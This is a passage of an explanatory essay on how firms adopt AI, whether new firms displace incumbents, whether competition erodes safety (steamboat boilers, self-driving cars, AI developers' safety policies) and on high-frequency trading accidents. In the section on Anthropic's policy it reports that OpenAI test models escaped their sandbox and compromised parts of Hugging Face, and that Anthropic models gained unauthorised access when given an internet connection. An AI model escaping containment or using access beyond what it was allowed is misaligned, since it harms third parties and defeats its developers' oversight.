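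Firooz and colleagues offer an explanation with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and gain market share. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of that share back. In the model, concentration starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI. The researchers put current use at about 18% and conclude that further adoption will probably make industries less concentrated. The Census Bureau also found 18% with its broader question, but about 10% with its narrower one. By the narrower measure, the United States had not yet reached the turning point in late 2025, so the forecast depends heavily on what counts as using AI.

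Payment data give a higher adoption rate than the Census. Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, counts a business as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure for September 2026 as 55.9%. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. In Ramp's data, adoption depends much more on a firm's industry than on its size. It is highest among information companies, with finance close behind, and lowest among restaurants and hotels.

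In July 2026, the 1% of US businesses that spent most on AI paid a median of $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times the typical company's figure of about $12, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project could reasonably point to this top 1% as the aggressive adopters it expects to set the pace. If so, other firms have been slow to follow. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported that AI spending reached a new peak in October, but only 1.65% higher than in September.

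Even at firms that used AI, most people used it lightly in the winter of 2025–26. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. The Census Bureau found a far lower share in the same months, so the gap must come from differences in the questions and the firms surveyed. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and a similar share said the same of productivity.

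Firms' answers to the Census Bureau that winter suggest a reason. Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it. 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had developed new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Most had therefore adopted AI without the kind of changes that eventually made electricity profitable.

Businesses still seem to use AI as a tool that people operate, though they may since have begun to hand whole tasks to AI agents. Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' AI use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at the weekend, much like their other spending. If agents were working around the clock without direction, usage should be more even. But people could still be starting agents during office hours and leaving them to do a great deal by themselves.

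The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to have a larger but still modest effect over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by a total of 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a productivity gain of 2.25%.

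## If established firms are slow, do new firms replace them quickly?

Counting the established firms that have changed can understate how much an economy has changed. Suppose established firms would need twenty years to reorganise around AI, but new firms built around it take most of their customers within eight. After eight years, most of the industry's output comes from firms that work the new way, even if no established firm has changed.

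This possibility came up in an exchange in February 2026, when the trading firm Citadel Securities published *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) in reply to predictions that AI would soon destroy office jobs on a large scale. According to Fortune (2026), it was aimed at a viral essay by Citrini Research, which Citadel Securities accused of assuming that AI would spread through the economy as fast as it improved itself. Citadel Securities answered that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". Earlier technologies spread slowly at first, then faster as costs fell, and then slowly again once the remaining adopters had less to gain. The firm also pointed out that the share of Americans using generative AI at work every day was stable.

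Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, accepted that established firms adopt AI slowly but tentatively suggested that this might not matter. If firms that understand AI become much more productive than their competitors, those competitors may close. Surveys could then find that few workers rely heavily on AI, even though the firms employing those few make a large share of sales.

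American firms that use AI account for a larger share of jobs than of firms. So far, this is only because large firms use AI more, and few large firms are new, so the difference doesn't show that new firms are replacing established ones.

New firms also avoid only some of the obstacles that Citadel Securities listed. They have no old habits to break, but they need the same chips, electricity and permits as everyone else. Citadel Securities argued in the note that rapid automation would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. In a follow-up in April, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) again named scarce computing and power as the main constraints, ahead of the models' ability. High computing prices would hurt a newcomer that uses AI for most of its work more than an incumbent that uses it for a little.

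Customers must also be able to leave. Offsetting Behaviour's example was some charts that one person quickly made with Claude, which the blogger thought were better than anything from Stats NZ, New Zealand's official statistics agency. But a government agency doesn't usually lose its budget because someone else makes better charts.

### Why established firms lag

In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio, but RCA saw little reason to pursue it. Sony, then a small and fairly new company, entered the American market with such radios, and for many years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

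*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains cases like this by distinguishing knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how they fit together. A maker of large ceiling fans already understands the blades and motor of a portable fan, but the portable fan combines them differently. Once an industry has settled on a design, firms stop asking how the parts should fit together, and the answer becomes built into who talks to whom and which information people pay attention to. When a rival rearranges the parts, the established firm may see only a minor variation on something it already makes.

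Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers. When competitors brought out smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in the meantime. It had strong reasons to hurry, so the delay looks more like inability than choice.

Henderson and Clark's distinction between changing a product's parts and changing how they fit together also applies to how a firm does its work. Giving staff a chatbot adds a part without changing how the work is organized, and most American firms with AI had done roughly that by early 2026. A new firm can choose how to organize its work from the start.

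Existing customers can hold a firm back too. In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) studied makers of computer disk drives and argued that customers' demands shape which technologies a firm spends money on. A well-managed firm can therefore neglect a new product because its current customers have not asked for it.

A third explanation is that an established firm doesn't want to compete with itself. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income if AI halves the hours, whereas a new firm that charges fixed fees has no such income to lose. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, also studied disk drives and estimated that this reluctance explained at least 57% of the gap between established firms and entrants in taking up new drives between 1981 and 1998.

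The method is easiest to follow in an earlier version, Igami (2013), which modelled manufacturers that decided each year whether to stay in the industry, leave it or start making the 3.5-inch drives that were replacing 5.25-inch ones. After fitting the model to firms' actual decisions, Igami reran it with each established firm split in two. One half made old drives, and the other could develop new ones regardless of the effect on the first. The gap between established firms and entrants shrank by about half. In another run, firms ignored the effect of their own moves on rivals, and the gap grew by 59%. The wish to move before rivals had therefore been speeding up the established firms, but not enough to close the gap.

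The model also implies that established firms could switch for less than it cost a newcomer to enter, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply unable to switch. However, most of the newcomer's cost was the general cost of entering the industry, and Igami acknowledges that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

Over five generations of disk drives, only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. The others gradually disappeared as demand for their old products shrank. Each generation lasted no more than a decade or two. Disk drives are about as favourable a case for rapid replacement as manufacturing offers, because buyers were replacing their computers anyway.

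### How long replacement took in shops and steel mills

American retail was slower, but its growth in output per unit of labour in the 1990s came almost entirely from replacement. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) used data on individual establishments to trace this growth to more productive establishments opening and much less productive ones closing, while stores that stayed open throughout contributed almost nothing.

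However, an establishment is a single store, so a new branch of an old chain counts as an entrant. The finding is strong evidence that new workplaces outperform old ones, but weaker evidence that new companies replace old ones.

Steel is a better guide to how long replacement takes. The big American steelmakers that were slow to install the basic oxygen furnace later lost customers to minimills, smaller plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore and coal. In *Reallocation and Technology*, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) used census records of individual plants from 1963 to 2002 to estimate how much steel each plant produced from given amounts of labour, materials and equipment, correcting for price differences. They then split the industry's growth into improvements at existing plants and shifts of output between plants.

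Productivity rose by 22% over the period. According to the published summary, about a third of this increase came from minimills displacing the older technology. In the 2013 version's detailed breakdown, 23% of the increase came from output shifting to minimills and another 21% from improvements at the minimills. About 30% more came from changes among the old-style mills, as the weaker ones closed and the better ones gained sales. By 2002 the surviving old-style mills were on average as productive as the minimills.

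Minimills took decades to capture most of the market for hot-rolled bar, a fairly simple steel product. Their share was 24% in 1977, 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. Over those 25 years, their bar sales grew about 11% a year faster than those of other mills. At that rate, newcomers with a tenth of a market would need about 21 years to reach half of it.

Replacement took even longer in sheet steel, because sheet has to be of higher quality and minimills could not make any until the mid-1980s. In 1997 they still made only about 15% of it. Established mills that specialised in sheet were much more likely to survive than those that made bar. Replacement therefore did not remove the delay while people learned to use the new technology, because the new firms had to do that learning instead.

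Offsetting Behaviour asked whether a large enough productivity gap would drive slow firms out. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that steel minimills got about 7.5% more output than older mills from the same inputs, while the typical spread in productivity between plants was around 30%. A well-run old mill could therefore easily be more productive than a badly run minimill. The 1.4% gain that surveyed executives expected from AI over three years would drive out very few competitors. New firms built around AI might have a much larger advantage, but this has not yet been shown.

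Established firms could also build the new kind of plant. About 9% of the steel firms owned both kinds, and these firms produced 43% of the industry's output. When one firm owns both, its old plant can lose customers to its new one without the firm losing them.

### Could AI make replacement faster?

A new steelmaker needs expensive mills that last for decades, but a new firm that sells advice, software or design can rent an AI model and start with a few people, so a shortage of capital should hold it back less. There is some evidence that this encourages new firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined all firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024 and found that generative AI led to more new firms, mainly small ones. The effect was strongest in areas where many people had AI-specific skills, so expertise still mattered even though models were cheap.

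New firms also organise themselves differently. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports research from Harvard and the business school INSEAD on start-ups built around AI. These firms were smaller than their peers, had fewer layers of management and employed a higher proportion of senior staff. Their entry-level hiring was 15% lower. Relying on senior people may limit how quickly such firms can multiply, since many of the people they need already work for established firms.

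The most striking cases come from software. Lovable, whose AI builds applications from written instructions, increased its annual recurring revenue from $100 million to more than $400 million between July 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Its staff grew from 45 to 146 over the same period, so even this company had to hire nearly as fast as its revenue grew. Revenue per employee, already very high at about $2.2 million, rose to about $2.7 million.

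A new firm can grow fast without taking customers from established firms. Many of Lovable's users may never have paid a programmer, in which case the company created a market and displaced nobody. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, cites analyses showing high revenue per employee at some AI-based firms, but cautions that this does not prove smaller teams are always more productive. Citadel Securities mentions a surge in new business applications in the United States, but many applicants never become serious competitors.

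In business software, where AI-based entrants should have the best chance, incumbents have kept important advantages. *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) points out that they hold the customer relationships and the data, and are successfully adding AI to their products. AI model developers are also moving into applications. Coding agents should make it cheaper for customers to leave an old supplier, for instance by rewriting the connections between their systems, but they also let customers build their own software instead of buying from a newcomer.

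The owner of an old-style steel mill could not convert it into a minimill, and so had to build a new plant or lose the business. A software company can add the same AI model that its challenger uses. It may be bad at reorganising around the model, as Henderson and Clark would expect, but it can often offer customers enough to stop them leaving. AI-based entrants therefore have less time to exploit their lead than minimills had, except where using AI well requires a thorough change in how the firm works or charges.

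Trust and licences matter more in banking and medicine. A new bank needs a licence and enough capital to satisfy its regulator. A new hospital needs buildings, licensed staff and agreements with insurers. These requirements protect depositors and patients, but they also make slow incumbents harder to replace. An AI company will often find it easier to sell to hospitals than to open one, and its growth then depends on how fast hospitals adopt its products. Patients can ask a chatbot some questions directly, but they can't get an operation from one. Parts of finance are more open to new firms, and automated trading firms displaced floor traders.

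New firms could replace established ones fastest where customers can switch easily, newcomers need no licence and incumbents would lose money by changing. Even there, the disk drive and steel cases suggest that replacement takes between several years and a few decades. AI could make replacement faster in software and some professional services, but the growth of a few start-ups does not yet show that it has.

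Replacement can also make an industry less careful even if no firm drops a safeguard. If an established firm reviews every AI-written report and a newcomer has never done so, each sale that moves to the newcomer reduces the number of reports reviewed. The newcomer may have a better way of catching errors, or it may have lower costs because it doesn't look for them.

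## Does competition make companies less careful with AI?

A company has less reason to pay for a safeguard when other people would bear most of the harm from an accident. Suppose a safety test costs a company $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear only $5 million. The test is worth doing for society but not for the company, and a company that runs it has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. If the law makes each company bear $30 million of the harm, the test saves each of them more than it costs.

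In a race to the bottom, careful companies lose to careless ones until all of them cut safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor call such races extremely common in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, citing American garment factories, meatpackers, mines, steamboats and early aviation. Customers can rarely judge how safe a product is, so careful firms gain little from their care. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their carelessness. Regulators can inspect companies, make them liable for harm, or require labels and certificates so that buyers know what they are getting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedies to work for AI, one sector at a time.

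### Steamboat boilers

In April 1838 the *Moselle* was the fastest steamboat on the western rivers, but another boat had recently come close to matching its speed. *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) recounts that the captain wanted to protect the boat's reputation. The *Moselle* was fuller than usual because people hoped to see how fast it was. One man got off in protest at the lack of care. All four boilers exploded as the boat left Cincinnati, and estimates of the dead range from 81 to 151.

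Racing may not have been the usual cause of steamboat boiler explosions. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept up steam during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with the boat. The water level fell, and the fires weakened the exposed metal. Haste contributed, but so did ignorance. Some engineers had trained for only three months, and many people believed that water inside a boiler could turn into explosive gas, so a captain without rivals could have made the same mistakes.

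Congress had considered a law after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, but did not pass it. Kentucky banned steamboat races and made owners liable for injuries, according to the Kentucky Historical Society, but state laws did little about boats that crossed state lines. Less than three months after the *Moselle* disaster, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), the first federal safety law for an industry. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, at five dollars per inspector. If a boiler burst, the law presumed negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour.

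Inspection and liability both failed. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains that inspectors competed for fees and captains could look for the most lenient one in any district they passed through, so the law started a second race to the bottom, among the inspectors who were supposed to stop the first. Juries were unwilling to convict crews of manslaughter for simple negligence. In ten years there were only 18 federal prosecutions and nine convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties partly or wholly cancelled. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid. The Commissioner of Patents heard that the strict presumption of negligence had driven responsible owners out of the business and left it to worse ones.

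In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. Every year, government-appointed inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. That limit was at most 110 pounds per square inch for high-pressure boilers. The inspectors also licensed pilots and engineers. Many western owners wanted the change. Langlois and his colleagues suggest that licensing may have freed owners from a trap in which each had a reason to hire cheap, unqualified engineers.

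The yearly accident rates that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers give these averages, per 100 million miles travelled by passengers and crew:

| Years | Law | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | Almost no federal safety law | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–52 | Owner-paid inspection and liability | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–60 | Government inspection and licensing | 0.2 | 2.8 |

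Boats had been getting safer since the 1820s, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 law beyond that trend, although the first fall looks like a success for the law. The 1852 law had a clear effect. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of the rate predicted from the earlier pattern. By 1860 it was a little under 60% of the predicted rate, because the predicted rate had also fallen. Better pumps had spread shortly before 1852 and may explain part of the drop.

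Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that regulation can make a competitive industry more careful. But Congress took 28 years after the New York explosion to pass a steamboat law that worked, and its earlier penalties achieved little. Competition did not make steamboats steadily more dangerous. Owners had some reason to be careful, since an explosion could destroy the boat, and by 1842 insurers had stopped covering that loss.

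### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars, where they think the careful company won. They describe Waymo as conservative and open about safety, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax. When they wrote in April 2025, Waymo had the best safety record, Uber had been forced to sell its unit, Cruise was about to close, and Tesla faced lawsuits.

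Two accidents did much to set back the self-driving programs at Uber and Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the suspension was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. Regulators could take a company's cars off the road even though they had written few detailed rules.

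Four companies are too few to establish that safety caused success. Better technology would make a company's cars both safer and more attractive to passengers. Waymo also had a rich parent, Alphabet, which could afford to wait. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Losing its permits had probably made both problems worse for Cruise, but it would have faced them anyway.

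Tesla is the hardest of the four to fit into the argument, because it was aggressive and stayed in business. In June 2025 it began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat. That August, six years after a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, a jury in Miami held the company liable and ordered it to pay about $243 million. If Tesla overtook Waymo without becoming more cautious, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

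They give social media as a counter-example to their own argument. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to fill their feeds with more posts chosen by algorithms, and the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety. Harm from social media is harder to trace than harm from a car crash, which happens at a known time and place and leaves a car that investigators can examine. If a teenager becomes depressed after two years of using several apps, there is no single event to investigate, and family, school or illness may also have contributed. Researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. A company that isn't clearly to blame doesn't lose its reputation or its licence.

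Society also had more than a century to develop standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not see safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

Some uses of AI are more like cars in this respect, and others are more like feeds. If a coding agent deletes a company's live data, the company knows what happened and bears much of the loss, so it has a good reason to add checks. If a chatbot gave slightly bad advice to millions of people, the harm would be much harder to trace. But even clear blame may not be enough to make companies careful. When the Grok chatbot began abusing people, it was clear which company was responsible. According to the AI Futures Project, millions of people still went back to relying on it for facts once it returned.

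### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

These examples concern care in deployment, which means deciding who may use a system and with what safeguards. Care in development means training and testing the system safely before release. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races in development because they expect harm to come mainly from use. But development can also harm outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

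Anthropic's promises covered both development and deployment. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that unconditional commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

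Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against careless competitors, when a race to the bottom is most likely. It had revised the policy three more times by late May.

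Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides rivalry in a post explaining the change. It said it had been unable to tell whether some models had crossed its thresholds, so it could not make a convincing case for other companies or governments to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. But an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

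This is good evidence that rivalry can weaken a safeguard, since Anthropic gives the behaviour of other developers as the reason in its own policy. However, Anthropic gave up a promise about the future, and the change does not show that it had already skipped a pause its old policy required.

The same post says the opposite idea, a "race to the top", has had some success. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also added filters to block requests for help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic says it introduced its own stricter safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Competing companies may therefore still adopt inexpensive safeguards, but face more pressure to skip those that would put them months behind.

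The revised policy also requires outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances. Anthropic will choose the reviewers, much as steamboat owners could choose their inspectors. The company says the reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest and will publish their findings, which gives outsiders some way to spot a lenient review. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably work best.

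### OpenAI's August pause

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed down without waiting for its rivals. According to its statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to strengthen training environments and extend monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run.

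OpenAI said that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable, and that its safety standards had to stay ahead of those risks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

OpenAI's pause shows that it does not always put speed first. But the pause followed a failure that people could trace to OpenAI and that had an identifiable victim, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies take more care when they can expect the blame. The pause on models meant for deployment also lasted only two weeks, so it is weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

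Axios reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Haste may have contributed to these incidents, but they don't show that competition caused them, since a developer without rivals could also make mistakes with an unfamiliar technology.

### Could the companies agree to slow down?

Developers that would each slow down if the others did could all benefit from an agreement, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single AI company can slow down without some involvement by regulators, according to Semafor.

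In 1852, Congress imposed the same inspections on all passenger steamboats, so their owners did not face this difficulty. By contrast, the federal review process that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in August 2026 was voluntary, and Axios reports that its details were not public.

Rules in one country may not be enough either. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to align their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Otherwise a developer could look for the most lenient country, as steamboat captains looked for the most lenient district.

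Some safeguards would need a government's help even if every company agreed to them. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting AI models from theft. The report found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

An AI model's danger is harder to measure than a boiler's. Congress could cap boiler pressure because inspectors could measure it and it was closely related to the danger. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial the company supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Developers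 that agreed to stop at a certain level of risk could therefore disagree about whether one of them had reached it.

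## What happened when trading firms competed on the speed of automation?

Share trading is probably the best civilian evidence that rivalry can speed up automation. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. By 2015, computers in London were racing to trade the same shares and winning by a few millionths of a second. Regulators investigated in detail two well-known accidents that happened during this shift.

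### Why a tiny lead can take the whole prize

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. When a new order meets the price of an offer on the list, the exchange's computer matches the two. It handles orders one at a time, and when several offers have the same price, it fills the oldest first.

Suppose a trading firm offers 1,000 shares in a fund that tracks the American stock market, at $100 each. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, so the shares are now worth $100.05. Whoever buys them first makes $50, and a firm that is a microsecond (a millionth of a second) later makes nothing. The firm that made the offer will try to cancel it, and loses $50 if it is too slow. Traders call buying at the outdated price latency arbitrage. It takes no secret information, because every fast firm can see the price in Chicago.

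In latency arbitrage, a machine slightly slower than the fastest one is almost worthless, so each time one firm speeds up, the others have to as well. In most industries, the second adopter still benefits. For example, a hospital that buys a surgical robot after its neighbour can still treat patients with it.

### From the trading floor to the algorithm

The Toronto Stock Exchange began matching orders by computer in 1977. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), by far the largest American exchange, took almost thirty years to follow fully. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that NYSE-listed stocks still traded mainly by hand on the exchange's floor until October 2006. Trading in stocks listed on its rival NASDAQ had already been highly automated for years.

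Changes in the rules explain much of the timing. In 1996 the SEC required dealers to show the public their customers' better-priced orders, which helped new electronic markets compete. Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, mattered more for the NYSE. Until then, other markets generally had to respect a better price on the NYSE even if a person on the floor had to respond to the order. The new rule protected only prices that computers could reach immediately. The NYSE then automated, and the market for its stocks changed within a few years:

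| Trading in NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

By one estimate, high-frequency traders, who use very fast computers to trade in large volumes, accounted for as much as 75% of American share trading in 2009.

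The NYSE largely chose to delay automation. The technology it needed was already in use elsewhere, but it could keep its trading floor while the rules protected it, and it gave up manual trading once that protection ended. Rivalry therefore produced a very fast change, after a long period in which other firms had developed the systems and regulators had opened the market.

### What the race was worth

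Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The two prices move together over longer periods, but not within a thousandth of a second, because one changes before the other. A fast trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other before the slower price catches up.

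According to the Richmond Fed's summary of the research, the median price gap between the two investments lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit from a typical gap did not fall. Faster equipment changed who won the money but did not reduce the amount available. Budish and his colleagues estimated that this pair offered profits of about $75 million a year. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data by roughly three milliseconds. Traders later switched to microwave links, which were faster still.

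Budish and colleagues consider this spending a waste caused by the way exchanges work. They propose collecting orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and matching them all at a single price. In the example above, several firms would have time to bid for the shares, and their bids would push the price towards $100.05. The highest bidder would win, and a microsecond's lead would rarely matter.

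One pair of investments is weak evidence about the whole market. Ordinary trading records are also incomplete, because they omit the failed orders of traders who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total. It counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it.

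For an average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds. Together, the races in each stock took up only 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for about 22% of the volume traded. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system.

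An average race was worth only about £2, but over a year the races were worth about £60 million in Britain and around $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is rough because it is extrapolated from nine weeks at one exchange, and other assumptions gave between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. Firms that offer shares for sale charge a little more to cover their losses from races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this adds about £53 to every £1 million traded outside the races, and that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. These amounts matter to a large fund but hardly at all to a household saving for retirement.

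Automation itself made trading cheaper, but most of the savings came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Few firms took part in that competition, and six of them won 82% of the races, so extreme speed never became standard among traders in general.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traces the crash to a large sale when investors were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

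High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, then sold them again to limit their risk. Soon they were largely passing contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. If 100,000 contracts were traded in a minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if hardly any buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

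At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover. But the sudden fall had already led many firms that trade individual shares to switch off their systems or withdraw their offers. Some of the offers that remained were "stub quotes", placeholders at prices that dealers never expected anybody to accept. A few shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index was down by nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, but by 3 p.m. most prices had returned to reasonable levels. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

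The report's explanation is incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to the fall. The fund that started the selling was careless to use an algorithm that ignored the price, but it was not competing on speed, and there is no sign that a rival pushed it to use one. Competition on speed mattered more afterwards, when the fast firms spread the fall through the market before people could react.

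### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 3 July the SEC approved a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August, and Knight updated its software so its customers could take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Part of the problem dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function divided a large order into many small ones, and a counter stopped it when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update was meant to replace the old code, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

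Knight began installing the update on 27 July. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the missed server began sending small orders continuously.

Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well. In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with billions of dollars of shares it did not want, and lost over $460 million. The account where these positions built up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the trading.

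The start date of the NYSE programme may have put Knight under time pressure, but the SEC does not blame haste or competition. A second technician could have checked the servers in far less time than the four weeks available. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, so the lack of them here was unusual even within the firm. Knight also bore most of the cost of the failure, which should have made it careful. Less than a year before, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after a team mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could send orders in error.

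### Which safeguards worked?

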